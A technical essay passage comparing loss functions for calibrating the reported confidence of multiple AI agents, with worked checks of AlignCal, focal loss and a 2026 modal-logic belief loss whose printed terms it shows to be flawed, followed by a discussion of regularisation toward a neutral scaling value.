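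Proper losses differ in how they weight decision thresholds. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe a 1989 result showing that practically every proper loss is a mixture of the losses from threshold decisions like this one. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log loss gives very heavy weight to those near 0 and 1. An observer whose decision thresholds are mostly around 0.9 can choose a proper loss that puts more weight there, and the expected loss will still be lowest when b = p.

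### When unequal penalties make sense

There is a reasonable case for penalising overconfidence more than underconfidence. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) do this in *UniGuard*, where they train a guardrail, a small model that labels text as safe or unsafe and can block it, pass it or send it to a person. They reason that a person can review a doubtful case, while nobody reviews text that the guardrail passes automatically. They also acknowledge that too much underconfidence overloads the review queue.

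Their loss is different from the weighted losses above, because it compares confidence with an estimated reliability r instead of a single outcome. Leaving out small tolerance margins, it is

λ_over × (c − r)² if c is above r, and λ_under × (r − c)² if c is below r

For a fixed r, the loss is lowest at c = r, whatever the two weights are. The weights matter only when the model cannot match r everywhere and has to err on one side. The weak point is r, the average probability the model gives to the correct label when the same case appears in other formats. This average measures the model's consistency as well as its accuracy, and it could differ noticeably from the observed frequency.

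Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, go further and construct unequal penalties that are strictly proper. One of them, written as a loss, is

1 − b if the answer is right, and −b − ln(1 − b) if it is wrong

The loss on a true answer is never more than 1, but a belief of 0.99 in a false answer gives a loss of 3.6. If an answer is true with probability p, a belief of b has an expected loss of p − b − (1 − p) ln(1 − b), which is still lowest at b = p. Overconfidence raises the expected loss more than underconfidence of the same size. At p = 0.8, a belief of 0.9 adds about twice as much to the minimum expected loss as a belief of 0.7.

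Tan and colleagues suggest such losses for models that lack the capacity to be both accurate and calibrated, or that are hard to train. In their reinforcement learning experiments on three small models, the losses that penalized overconfidence more heavily generally produced less of it. The idea should carry over to per-agent scaling. A single ratio or temperature rarely matches an agent's accuracy at every confidence level, so some error will remain, and this kind of loss shifts more of that error toward underconfidence. This seems strictly better than weighting the outcomes, since it gives the same protection without distorting the beliefs that can be fitted well.

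*Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) makes a different argument for unequal penalties. It penalises wrong answers more heavily when reinforcement learning has made the model more likely to produce them than a reference copy is. The penalty is meant to change which answers the model gives, so the objection about thresholds does not apply.

### AlignCal

Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Refine and Align*, use a loss close to the absolute gap. In their system, four small vision-language models answer a question about a picture, and other agents then debate the answers. They fine-tune the first four with a loss called AlignCal. If t is the probability a model gives to the true option and m is the highest probability it gives to any option, then

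AlignCal = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)m

One loss starts from the average absolute gap between confidence and correctness, which is never smaller than the expected calibration error (ECE). Correctness jumps between 0 and 1, so it is useless for gradient-based training, and the loss replaces it with a substitute, t.

Minimising an upper bound sounds safe, but it can move the ECE the wrong way. Their own illustration is a classifier that reports 0.9 for five patients and is right about three. The average gap is 0.42 and the ECE is 0.3. Here is what happens at other confidences:

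| Confidence for all five | Average absolute gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

The perfectly calibrated confidence has the worst gap of the three. Substituting t does not remove the problem. On a yes/no question where "yes" is right with any probability above 0.5, AlignCal by itself is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 1.

However, Pandey and colleagues never use it alone. Their total loss is focal loss plus twice AlignCal. Focal loss is log loss multiplied by a factor that shrinks when the model already gives the true option a high probability:

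−(1 − t)² ln t

They call it strictly proper, which is wrong. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that it is not, and that whenever its optimum puts the top probability between 0.5 and 1, that probability is too low. The two parts of the total therefore pull in opposite directions. For a yes/no question, the optimum can be worked out numerically:

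| True probability of "yes" | AlignCal alone | Focal loss alone | Focal loss + 2 × AlignCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

Focal loss prevents complete certainty because it grows without limit as the probability assigned to a true option approaches zero, but the combined loss is still not proper. The confidence that minimizes it is slightly too low when the true probability is 0.6 and too high at 0.8 and 0.95. The size of the error depends on the weight.

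AlignCal performed better in experiments than this might suggest. For Gemma 3 4B on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, adding AlignCal to focal loss cut the ECE from 0.232 to 0.058. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, the ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.137. A plausible explanation is that focal loss had left the model underconfident and AlignCal raised its confidence again. The results for different weights fit this explanation, with an ECE of about 0.14 at weights of 1 and 2, 0.19 at 3 and 0.20 at 4.

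Focal loss can also be useful even though it is improper. AIhub's *Improving calibration by relating focal loss, temperature scaling, and properness* (2024) explains that networks trained with proper losses tend to be calibrated on their training data but overconfident on new data, so a loss that lowers confidence can cancel some of the error. This argument is about training large networks, whereas a one-parameter map fitted to a separate record is much less able to overfit, so it has less need for a loss that deliberately lowers confidence.

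In the full debate system, the benefit was less consistent. Adding AlignCal to focal loss lowered the ECE from 0.180 to 0.055 on ScienceQA but raised it from 0.073 to 0.098 on VQA-RAD. Applying Dirichlet calibration to the debate's final confidences, without changing the agents, gave an ECE of 0.041 on VQA-RAD.

### The correctness-aware loss

*Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness* (2024) starts from the objection that log loss, which it calls cross-entropy, can raise confidence in a wrong prediction. In one example, an image classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.412 and a wrong class 0.455. A calibrator trained with log loss raises the wrong class's probability to 0.538.

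Fitting a temperature with cross-entropy can make a classifier more confident in a wrong answer. The loss is −ln t, where t is the probability of the true class, so anything that raises t lowers the loss. Lowering the temperature moves probability from the unlikely classes to the leading ones. If the true class is a close second, it can gain a little while the wrong class ahead of it gains more. Lowering the temperature slightly reduces the loss whenever the true class's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) is above the average logit, weighted by the current probabilities.

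For example, a model might give an image's four possible classes logits of 1.8, 2.0, 0.1 and 0.05, where the first class is the true one. The best temperature for this image is about 0.68, which raises the probability of the true class from 0.388 to 0.400 and that of the wrong prediction from 0.474 to 0.538. Cases like this made up 2–8% of the ImageNet images used for fitting.

The complaint does not apply when the target is correctness itself, as it is in per-agent calibration. The log loss on a wrong answer is then −ln(1 − b), which rises with the belief b, so a wrong answer can only push belief down. Fitting may still raise belief in a particular wrong answer if the agent is underconfident overall and its right answers outweigh the wrong ones. This is appropriate because the observer cannot know in advance which answers are wrong.

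The proposed replacement is the average distance between confidence and correctness. When confidence is a single number, this is the absolute gap again, so the loss still favors extreme values. (Squaring the distance would give the Brier score.) The paper accepts extreme values as a goal because a calibrator that gave 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one would have an ECE of zero. But this requires knowing which answers are right. When a group of answers is 70% correct and nothing distinguishes them, the loss is lowest if they all get a confidence of 1.

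To help tell right from wrong, the calibrator looks at how the classifier responds to rotated, grey and recoloured copies of each image. It then chooses a separate temperature for every image. With the same inputs, the two losses compare as follows, averaged over ten classifiers:

| Test images | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, correctness-aware | Brier, cross-entropy | Brier, correctness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
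| ImageNet validation | 0.034 | 0.046 | 0.129 | 0.119 |
| ObjectNet (unfamiliar settings) | 0.209 | 0.103 | 0.183 | 0.146 |

The correctness-aware loss clearly did better on unfamiliar images, and it also lowered Brier scores, so the gain was not limited to ECE. But the comparison changes both the target and the shape of the loss. Training a calibrator on the same inputs with log loss on correctness would separate the two effects, but the published comparisons do not include such a calibrator.

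## A 2026 loss built from the logic of belief, worked through

*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) derives a per-agent correction from modal logic, the logic of necessity, knowledge and belief. The first version, posted in February, tests the correction on simulated agents, some of which hallucinate, meaning that they give false answers with high confidence. The equations are short enough to check by hand, and they contain two mistakes that would be easy to make elsewhere. A value meant to be neutral is not, and one term rewards belief in false answers.

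### Belief in modal logic

Modal logic extends ordinary logic with operators such as "necessarily φ" and "agent a believes φ", where φ is any statement. Logicians usually define these operators using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. An accessibility relation lists the worlds an agent considers possible, and the agent believes φ if φ is true in all of them. Suppose a man saw rain this morning and has not looked outside since. The street is wet in every world he considers possible, so he believes the street is wet.

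Unlike belief, knowledge requires the actual world to be among those the agent considers possible, so whatever an agent knows is true. If the sun has dried the street, the man's belief is false because he has ruled out the actual world. Sulc recommends the logic of knowledge for claims that someone can verify, such as sensor readings and cryptographic signatures. For the confidence of language models, he recommends the logic of belief, also called doxastic logic.

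*Modal Logical Neural Networks* (Sulc, 2025) had already made this logic trainable by gradient descent. Statements have truth values between 0 and 1, a smooth version of the minimum replaces "true in every accessible world", and the accessibility relation can itself be fitted. Training lowers a contradiction loss, which measures how far the system is from satisfying its designer's rules. Sulc acknowledges that the framework loses some statistical accuracy in return for more consistent output.

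The contradiction loss usually supplements an ordinary task loss. On the PyPI page for *torchmodal*, Sulc's code library, the combined loss is a task loss plus a weighted contradiction loss. The calibration study has no separate task loss, so its loss consists only of the contradiction terms and a penalty. Its equations also contain no possible worlds or accessibility relation. Belief is one number computed from one reported confidence, and mainly the form of the loss remains from the logic.

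### The map and the three terms

A hallucination, in Sulc's definition, is the conjunction "agent a believes φ, and φ is false". In the many-valued logic he uses, if two statements have truth values u and v, their conjunction has the value max(0, u + v − 1). The belief b is the truth value of "agent a believes φ", and the outcome y is the truth value of φ. The hallucination then has the truth value

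max(0, b + (1 − y) − 1)

This equals b if the answer is wrong and zero if it is right. For example, a belief of 0.8 in a false answer is a hallucination to degree 0.8.

The belief comes from the reported confidence c and a scaling parameter θ between 0 and 2:

b = sigmoid(ln c + ln θ)

(The original adds a tiny constant inside each logarithm to avoid log 0.) Sulc intends θ above 1 to boost an underconfident agent, θ below 1 to discount a hallucinating one, and θ = 1 to be neutral.

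The loss has three terms:

| Term | Formula as printed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | max(0, b + (1 − y) − 1) | 1 |
| Correct answers | max(0, 1 − b − y + 1) | 1 |
| Penalty | \|θ − 1\| | 0.1 |

The falsehood term alone is a one-sided loss that would drive θ to 0. Sulc credits the second term with preventing a solution that lowers every belief. In his account, the penalty is instead meant to stop extreme adjustments that the evidence does not support.

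### The simulated agents

Sulc simulated five agents over 500 question-answering interactions. He designed two to be well calibrated, one to be underconfident and two to hallucinate. Training ran for 200 passes through the data, in a new random order each time.

| Agent | Profile | Mean confidence when wrong | Accuracy | Learned θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Well calibrated | 0.30 | 0.90 | 2.00 |
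| 1 | Underconfident | 0.25 | 0.85 | 2.00 |
| 2 | Moderate hallucinator | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.26 |
| 3 | Well calibrated | 0.35 | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| 4 | Severe hallucinator | 0.88 | 0.40 | 1.02 |

He reads these values as evidence that the method learned which agents to trust. The three reliable agents get the largest boost available, agent 2 gets "modest discounting", and agent 4 gets "near-zero trust". As his main example, he says a confidence of 0.80 from agent 4 deserves less trust than 0.60 from agent 1.

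He then used the falsehood term to detect hallucinations, which he defined as wrong answers for which the agent's confidence was above 0.6. About 20% of the interactions met this definition. Of the answers the detector flagged, 84.4% were hallucinations (precision), and it flagged 95.0% of all hallucinations (recall). Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.894, compared with 0.667 for a simple rule based on confidence above 0.7.

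The learned values rank the agents sensibly, but 1.26 and 1.02 are both above 1, so by Sulc's definition they boost the two hallucinators. A severe hallucinator's value should have ended up well below 1.

### Why θ = 1 is not neutral

The formula for belief simplifies. Since ln c + ln θ = ln(cθ), and the sigmoid of ln x is x / (1 + x),

b = cθ / (1 + cθ)

At θ = 1 this is c / (1 + c), which is always lower than c. The "neutral" setting therefore reduces a confidence of 0.9 to 0.9 / 1.9 = 0.47, just under even odds.

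| Reported confidence | Belief at θ = 0.5 | Belief at θ = 1 | Belief at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The highest belief the map can produce is 2/3, for an agent that reports a confidence of 1 and has the largest θ allowed, even if the agent is right every time it reports 1. Sulc's "maximum boost" raises only confidences below 0.5 and lowers those above it. Leaving a confidence c unchanged requires θ = 1 / (1 − c), which is 2 for a confidence of 0.5 and 10 for a confidence of 0.9, so no single θ leaves every confidence unchanged.

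The mistake comes from mixing two scales. The sigmoid converts log-odds into a probability, but ln c is the logarithm of a probability, not its odds. The map therefore treats a confidence of 0.9 as odds of 0.9 to 1, when the right odds are 9 to 1. Changing either half of the formula fixes this. Replacing ln c with logit(c) gives the odds factor, and replacing the sigmoid with an exponential gives the ratio map, b = θc. Both leave confidence unchanged at θ = 1.

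Sulc describes the logarithm as making the correction multiplicative on the confidence scale. That is true of the product cθ, but the sigmoid then compresses the result. This is probably why the error is hard to see in the formula, though it becomes obvious when a confidence of 0.9 is put through it with θ = 1.

### The printed loss ignores false answers

The second term was meant to reward belief in right answers. As printed, it is max(0, 1 − b − y + 1), which equals 2 − b − y. For a right answer this is 1 − b, which falls as belief rises, as intended. For a wrong answer it is 2 − b, which also falls as belief rises, so the term rewards belief in wrong answers too.

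With both weights equal to 1, the reward for believing a false answer exactly cancels the charge for it:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood term | 0 | b |
| Correct-answer term, as printed | 1 − b | 2 − b |
| Sum | 1 − b | 2 |

A wrong answer has a loss of 2 whatever the belief b in it. Only the part of the loss that changes with b can move θ, so wrong answers contribute nothing to the fit. The mean confidence when wrong, which Sulc describes as the key signal for detecting hallucinations, therefore has no effect on the learned parameters.

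Changing the weight on the second term does not fix this. With a weight of λ, the loss on a wrong answer is 2λ + (1 − λ)b. If λ is below 1, the loss still penalizes belief in falsehoods, but less. If λ is above 1, the loss rewards that belief, so increasing the weight to protect right answers would make the hallucinations worse.

The remaining loss is one-sided in the opposite direction, counting only disbelief in true answers. Without the penalty, minimizing it would push θ to 2 for any agent that had ever been right.

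### Predicting the learned values

If this reading is right, the learned values should follow from the accuracies and the penalty. Suppose an agent is right with probability p and reports confidence c on its right answers. Leaving out the constant, its average loss is

p(1 − b) + 0.1|θ − 1|

A small increase in θ raises belief at the rate c / (1 + cθ)². Starting from θ = 1, it is worth raising θ further as long as p times this rate is greater than 0.1, the cost of the penalty per unit of θ. The two are equal at

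θ = (√(10pc) − 1) / c

If the formula gives less than 1, θ stays at 1, and if it gives more than 2, θ stops at 2.

Sulc's table omits the confidence on right answers, so the calculation has to assume a value, and about 0.9 is reasonable. Agent 0, for example, is right 90% of the time and has a mean confidence of 0.30 when wrong, so its mean confidence when right would need to be 0.97 for its overall confidence to match its accuracy. The underconfident agent presumably reports a lower value.

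Take agent 2, with p = 0.55 and c = 0.9. The square root of 4.95 is 2.22, and (2.22 − 1) / 0.9 = 1.36. Here are all five:

| Agent | Accuracy | θ predicted from the printed loss | θ reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.36 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

The fit is close for a calculation that assumes one number, the confidence, and the choice of that number hardly matters. Any confidence from 0.7 to 1 gives agent 2 a θ between 1.34 and 1.38, agent 4 a θ of 1.00, and the other three between 1.91 and 2.00. The largest error, for agent 2, is about what chance would produce. If agent 2's accuracy in the simulated record was 51% instead of the intended 55%, the formula would give 1.27. That 4-point difference is within the standard error, which is 5 points if the interactions were split equally, with 100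 answers per agent.

The formula also explains why agent 4 ended at θ = 1.00. At that point, the upward pull from right answers is p × c / (1 + c)², or 0.0997 for this agent, which is slightly less than the penalty's opposing pull of 0.1. An agent that was wrong every time would have no upward pull and would also end at 1.00. Because no agent can finish below 1 under the printed loss, θ can't be used to distinguish an agent that hallucinates severely from one that is always wrong.

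Sulc's interpretation of the parameters therefore fails for the agents it was mainly about. At θ = 1.02, a confidence of 0.88 from agent 4 becomes a belief of 0.47. That belief is still above the agent's accuracy of 0.40, and it is hard to describe as almost completely ignoring the agent's report.

### The term he probably meant

The intended second term is easy to guess. The falsehood term measures "believed and false", so its mirror image measures "true and not believed", which in the same logic is

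max(0, (1 − b) + y − 1) = max(0, y − b)

The printed version has two signs reversed. The paper's general rule also supports the corrected form. It sets the penalty for violating "if φ then ψ" to max(0, φ − ψ), and the statement here would be "if the answer is true, then believe it".

With this term, a right answer costs 1 − b and a wrong one costs b. This is the absolute gap between belief and outcome, a linear loss with equal weights. It would be a real improvement, because wrong answers would pull θ down. But it is still improper, and it would not have produced the result Sulc describes. Using the same assumed confidence of 0.9 on right answers and the reported means on wrong ones, the learned values would be roughly these:

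| Agent | Reported | Printed term | Intended term | Intended term, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 1.71 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.79 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Agent 4 stays at 1.00 even with the intended term. Its wrong answers now pull θ down more strongly than its right answers pull it up, but the difference is only about 0.05, and the penalty's opposing pull is 0.1. Without the penalty, every agent's θ goes to one end of its range or the other, as expected with a linear loss. Agent 2, which is right only 55% of the time, would then get the same maximum boost as agent 0.

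The reported values suggest that the program minimised the printed expression, and that the error was not just a typing mistake in the paper. This is clearest for Agent 2. The intended term would put Agent 2 at 1.26 only if the agent were right about 75% of the time, which is far too high to be a chance deviation from 55%. Some other difference between the program and the paper could perhaps produce the same numbers, but the printed loss already accounts for them.

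A proper loss does better even with the faulty map. For this map, log loss without a penalty is lowest when the average belief equals the accuracy, if some θ in the range achieves that. For agent 4 this happens at θ = 0.75, which is below 1, as Sulc's reading requires. The reliable agents would still stop at θ = 2 with beliefs that are much too low, because the map cannot go any higher.

### What the correction does to calibration

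The paper does not report an ECE or a Brier score for the corrected beliefs. The averages below use the learned values of θ, the reported confidence on wrong answers, and the same assumed confidence of 0.9 on right answers.

| Agent | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Mean belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
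| 4 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.48 |

The correction makes the two hallucinators much better calibrated. Agent 4's overconfidence falls from about 49 points to 8. When θ is near 1, the map sends every high confidence to around a half, which happens to be close to these agents' accuracy. That coincidence, not anything the method learned, accounts for most of the improvement. The correction makes the three reliable agents worse calibrated, raising their underconfidence from about 5 points to between 25 and 28.

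If every answer has the mean confidence for its agent and outcome, the average Brier score over the five agents rises from 0.157 before the correction to 0.171 after it. This estimate is rough because real confidences would be spread around their means, but it shows no overall improvement.

The ranking between agents is more reliable. A confidence of 0.80 from agent 4 becomes a belief of 0.45, and a confidence of 0.60 from agent 1 becomes 0.55, so Sulc's main example is correct. Under the printed loss, θ rises with accuracy, so an observer who only wants to choose between conflicting answers would usually favor the more accurate agent. The observer could get the same benefit from each agent's accuracy alone, without the logic of belief.

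Sulc calls the learning unsupervised because nobody tells the program which agents are trustworthy. But the outcome y still appears in both main terms, so the method needs the same marked answers as any other way of fitting a correction. He acknowledges that someone must be able to verify the answers afterwards.

### A detector that needs the answer key

To detect hallucinations, Sulc used the falsehood term, max(0, b − y), as the score. This term includes the true outcome, so every right answer scores exactly zero, whatever the agent's confidence. The clean separation between right answers and hallucinations is therefore built into the score, even though the detection results look like the strongest evidence for the method. The score also cannot be used to flag an error before somebody has marked the answer.

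Without y, the score would be b itself, which is highest for confident answers from the reliable agents, so it would not be a useful alarm. At a confidence of 0.9, agent 0 would score 0.64 and agent 4 only 0.48, and the alarm would go off first for the agent that is usually right.

Since right answers always score zero, the detector only has to separate wrong answers with confidence above 0.6 from those with lower confidence. Reported confidence does this perfectly, by definition. The belief score does too if all agents have the same θ. If θ = 1 for every agent, a threshold of 0.375 corresponds to a confidence of 0.6, and precision and recall would both be 1.

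The learned values of θ make the detector worse than that. Sulc's threshold was 0.401, which corresponds to a different confidence for each agent:

| Agents | θ | Wrong answers flagged if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 3 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.66 |

The detector flags a wrong answer from Agent 0 at a confidence of 0.4, which does not count as a hallucination, but misses a wrong answer from Agent 4 at 0.62, which does. It is strictest with the reliable agents and most lenient with the severe hallucinator. These mismatches account for all the false alarms (about one flag in six) and all the missed hallucinations.

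The comparison with the simple rule also has problems. Sulc says the rule flags every answer with a confidence above 0.7, and reports a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 50%. A precision of 1.000 means the rule never flagged a right answer. But he also says the well-calibrated agents are right about 80% of the time when they report 80% confidence, and the rule should have flagged those right answers too. It was probably applied only to wrong answers. The recall is also oddly low. Most hallucinations come from agents 2 and 4, whose mean confidence when wrong is 0.75 and 0.88, so a cut-off of 0.7 should catch well over half of them.

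Sulc also misstates the size of the improvement in F1, giving it as 34 percentage points, or 6.7% in relative terms. F1 rises from 0.667 to 0.894, which is a gain of 23 points, or 34% relative to the baseline.

### The November revision

Sulc revised the paper heavily in November 2026, and the calibration study is no longer in it. The new version has six case studies, none of which turns reported confidence into belief. Sulc is also much more careful in this version about solutions that satisfy a loss without being useful.

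One of its first examples is the traffic rule that a car must not move when the light is red. Training lowers the permission to drive through a red light until the rule holds. Sulc warns that forbidding every move would also satisfy the rule. This is the same kind of failure as believing nothing to avoid believing a falsehood. In the full driving study, demonstrations by compliant drivers and a requirement that some move is always permitted prevent this solution.

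In a study of warehouse robots, each robot sees only some of eight shelves and reports, for each shelf, that it knows the shelf is occupied, knows it is empty, or does not know. The program has to learn each robot's accessibility relation, which describes the arrangements of boxes the robot cannot tell apart. If it trains only on the "know" reports, the relation becomes empty, because a robot that considers no world possible counts as knowing everything. If it trains only on the "do not know" reports, the relation becomes full. When trained on both kinds of report, one version of the model recovered in all five runs exactly which shelves each robot could see.

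The same study includes a robot whose camera always shows shelf 7 as occupied. The program scores each robot from 0 to 1 on how closely its learned relation satisfies the condition that separates knowledge from belief. The faulty robot scored 0.48, and the others scored at least 0.96. When Sulc added the usual conditions for knowledge as soft penalties during training, the faulty robot's score rose to 0.98, as if its camera worked. An assumption built into the fit can hide a fault that the fit was meant to reveal, so Sulc advises imposing only conditions that are known to hold.

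The closest successor to the calibration study uses five drones, of which three are healthy, one is inaccurate and one is an attacker that sends false reports. Each drone has a trust value t between 0 and 1. Whenever one drone's report conflicts with what another has observed, the loss includes the size of the conflict, M, multiplied by both drones' trust values. Trusting no drone would reduce this part of the loss to zero, so a second part, 7(1 − t)² for each drone, penalizes distrust.

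For one drone, with the trust in the others held fixed, the best value is easy to work out. If S is the sum of its conflicts, each multiplied by the trust in the other drone, then

t = 1 − S / 14

with a minimum of 0. A drone with no conflicts gets a trust of exactly 1, and trust falls steadily as the conflicts add up. This loss does what the earlier one was supposed to do. Over 100 simulated rounds the attacker's final trust averaged 0.01, the inaccurate drone's median was 0.53, and no healthy drone fell below 0.74. The drones had to carry a baton around obstacles, and they succeeded in 99% of rounds with learned trust, compared with 2% when they believed every report. Simply using the three drones with the fewest failed checks reached 86%, so much of the gain was available without fitting anything. The trust values are also not probabilities that a report is correct, and Sulc chose the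 weight of 7 by hand.

Another new study builds a profile for each of seventeen code reviewers, most of them language models, from 328 labelled code changes. Each profile records which reports are possible when the code is correct and which are possible for each kind of bug. The resulting rule made the right decision 86.7% of the time on functions it had not seen. Accepting any change that passed the automatic tests was right 93.6% of the time, and ordinary logistic regression reached 98.5%, though it needed reports from every reviewer. The logical rule needed much less reviewing, because it stopped asking once the answer was settled. Its errors came from rounding rare reports down to impossible. If a reviewer raised a certain false alarm on 9% of correct changes, the rule treated that report as impossible for correct code, so a single false alarm permanently ruled out the right answer. Sulc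 notes that the method does not give probabilities, and suggests keeping the relation between code and reports graded where accuracy matters most.

One limitation he lists applies directly to the abandoned study. Training fits the parameters to the rules it is given, and the loss does not show whether a rule is wrong. The February loss could reach its minimum and produce a plausible ranking of the five agents even though false answers had no influence on the fit.

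## Regularisation toward the neutral value

Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss that grows as a parameter moves away from a chosen value, usually the neutral one. In per-agent calibration, it works well for keeping a short record from producing an extreme correction. It might also stop a one-sided loss from driving belief to zero, but whether it does depends almost entirely on the penalty's weight, which someone has to choose.

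### A penalty against a one-sided loss

Sulc's three-term loss included the penalty 0.1|θ − 1|. Suppose the loss had contained only that penalty and the falsehood term, with nothing to reward belief in right answers. For an agent that is wrong with frequency q and reports confidence c when it is wrong, Sulc's map b = cθ / (1 + cθ) and a penalty weight λ give an average loss of

q × cθ / (1 + cθ) + λ|θ − 1|

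Both terms rise when θ goes above 1, so the best θ is at most 1. Between 0 and 1 the falsehood term is concave, rising steeply near 0 and then flattening. The penalty is a straight line there, so the sum is also concave, and a concave curve has its lowest point at one end of the interval. The best θ is therefore either 0, where the loss is λ, or 1, where the loss is qc / (1 + c). Belief collapses to θ = 0 whenever qc / (1 + c) is larger than λ.

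An agent that is wrong 60% of the time at a confidence of 0.88 has a falsehood loss of 0.6 × 0.88 / 1.88 = 0.28 at θ = 1. Here it is beside two of Sulc's other simulated agents, at three penalty weights:

| Wrong answers | Confidence when wrong | Falsehood loss at θ = 1 | Best θ, λ = 0.1 | Best θ, λ = 0.25 | Best θ, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 45% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
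| 10% | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The penalty has an all-or-nothing effect. At Sulc's weight of 0.1, the first two agents lose all belief, although they are right 40% and 55% of the time. At 0.3, no agent is corrected. If the first agent reports 0.88 on every answer, a calibrated belief of 0.40 needs θ = 0.76, and no weight produces that value.

For some weights, the result also depends on where fitting starts. With λ = 0.2, gradient descent for the first agent converges to θ = 0 from any starting point below about 0.71 and to θ = 1 from any above it. A program that starts at the neutral value would return θ = 1, and the result would look stable even though θ = 0 has the lower loss.

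A squared penalty, λ(θ − 1)², can stop in between. For the same agent it still gives θ = 0 at λ = 0.1, but about 0.92 at λ = 1. This looks more like a fitted correction, but the weight is doing the work. The ratio map, b = γc, makes that easy to see, because the best value has a simple formula (with a minimum of 0):

γ = 1 − qc / (2λ)

An agent that always reports a confidence of 0.88 and is right 40% of the time needs γ = 0.45, which this formula gives when λ = 0.48. With the same λ, an agent that always reports 0.9 and is right 90% of the time gets γ = 0.91, which lowers its belief to 0.82 even though it needed no correction. Any agent that makes mistakes gets a γ below the neutral value, however well calibrated it was, because the loss leaves out its right answers.

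More data makes the problem worse if the program sums the losses instead of averaging them, because the falsehood loss grows with every mistake while the penalty stays the same size. With λ = 1 and the absolute penalty, the scaling parameter collapses after about 43 answers even for the agent that is wrong only 10% of the time and has a confidence of 0.30 when it is wrong.

### Short records under a proper loss

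With a proper loss, fitting to the data already moves the parameter toward a value that gives calibrated beliefs, so the penalty only has to limit the effect of a few lucky or unlucky answers.

Suppose an agent gives ten answers at a confidence of 0.9 and all ten are right. The log loss falls every time the odds factor θ rises, so the fit sends θ to infinity and belief to 1. The next wrong answer then has an infinite loss. Adding (ln θ)² to the summed log loss changes the best value to the solution of

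2 ln θ = 10(1 − b)

which is θ ≈ 1.43, with a belief of 0.93. Ten right answers out of ten are some evidence that the agent is underconfident, and a rise from 0.90 to 0.93 seems about right for evidence that weak. A hundred out of a hundred would raise the belief to 0.97.

A perfect record is the extreme case, since Mattei and Loureiro prove that a single mistake keeps a classifier's fitted temperature above zero. Even then, the estimate can be poor. In the simulations of *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026), the error in a fitted inverse temperature (1/T) kept falling as the fitting set grew from 128 to 8,192 answers, and few agents have nearly that many marked answers.

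### What the penalty assumes

The summed log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the fitted beliefs assign to the observed outcomes. In Bayesian statistics, adding the negative logarithm of a prior (a distribution that describes what parameter values were plausible before the data arrived) and minimising the total gives the most probable parameter value. If the prior for ln θ is a normal distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation s, the term to add is, up to a constant,

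(ln θ)² / (2s²)

A penalty weight of 1 corresponds to s = 0.71, which amounts to expecting about two thirds of agents to need an odds factor between one half and two. A smaller weight suits anyone who thinks language models are often much further off than this.

The penalty should apply to ln θ because θ multiplies the odds. Halving the odds and doubling them are corrections of the same size in opposite directions, and (ln θ)² is 0.48 for both, while (θ − 1)² is 0.25 for halving and 1 for doubling. At θ = 0, which means total disbelief in everything the agent says, (θ − 1)² is still only 1. The logarithmic penalty grows without limit as θ approaches 0, so the fitted θ can never reach 0. For the same reasons, the temperature penalty should apply to ln T.

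Even the logarithmic penalty does not fix a one-sided loss. It keeps belief above zero, but belief still moves closer to zero as evidence accumulates. With a summed falsehood term and a weight of 1, the agent that is wrong 60% of the time at 0.88 confidence gets a belief of 0.08 after 100 answers and 0.01 after 1,000.

Under a proper loss, more evidence is what makes the penalty harmless. The summed loss grows with the record and the penalty doesn't, so the prior matters less and less. This stops being true if the program averages the loss over answers, as many do, because dividing the data term by n has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by n. The table shows the belief for an agent that says 0.9 and is right 80% of the time, with a penalty weight of 1:

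| Marked answers | Belief, summed log loss | Belief, averaged log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

In the last column, the agent stays overconfident no matter how long it is observed. The mistake is easy to make because both versions of the program look reasonable and differ only in a division. An averaged loss needs a weight of λ/n to match a summed loss with weight λ.

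### A medical example

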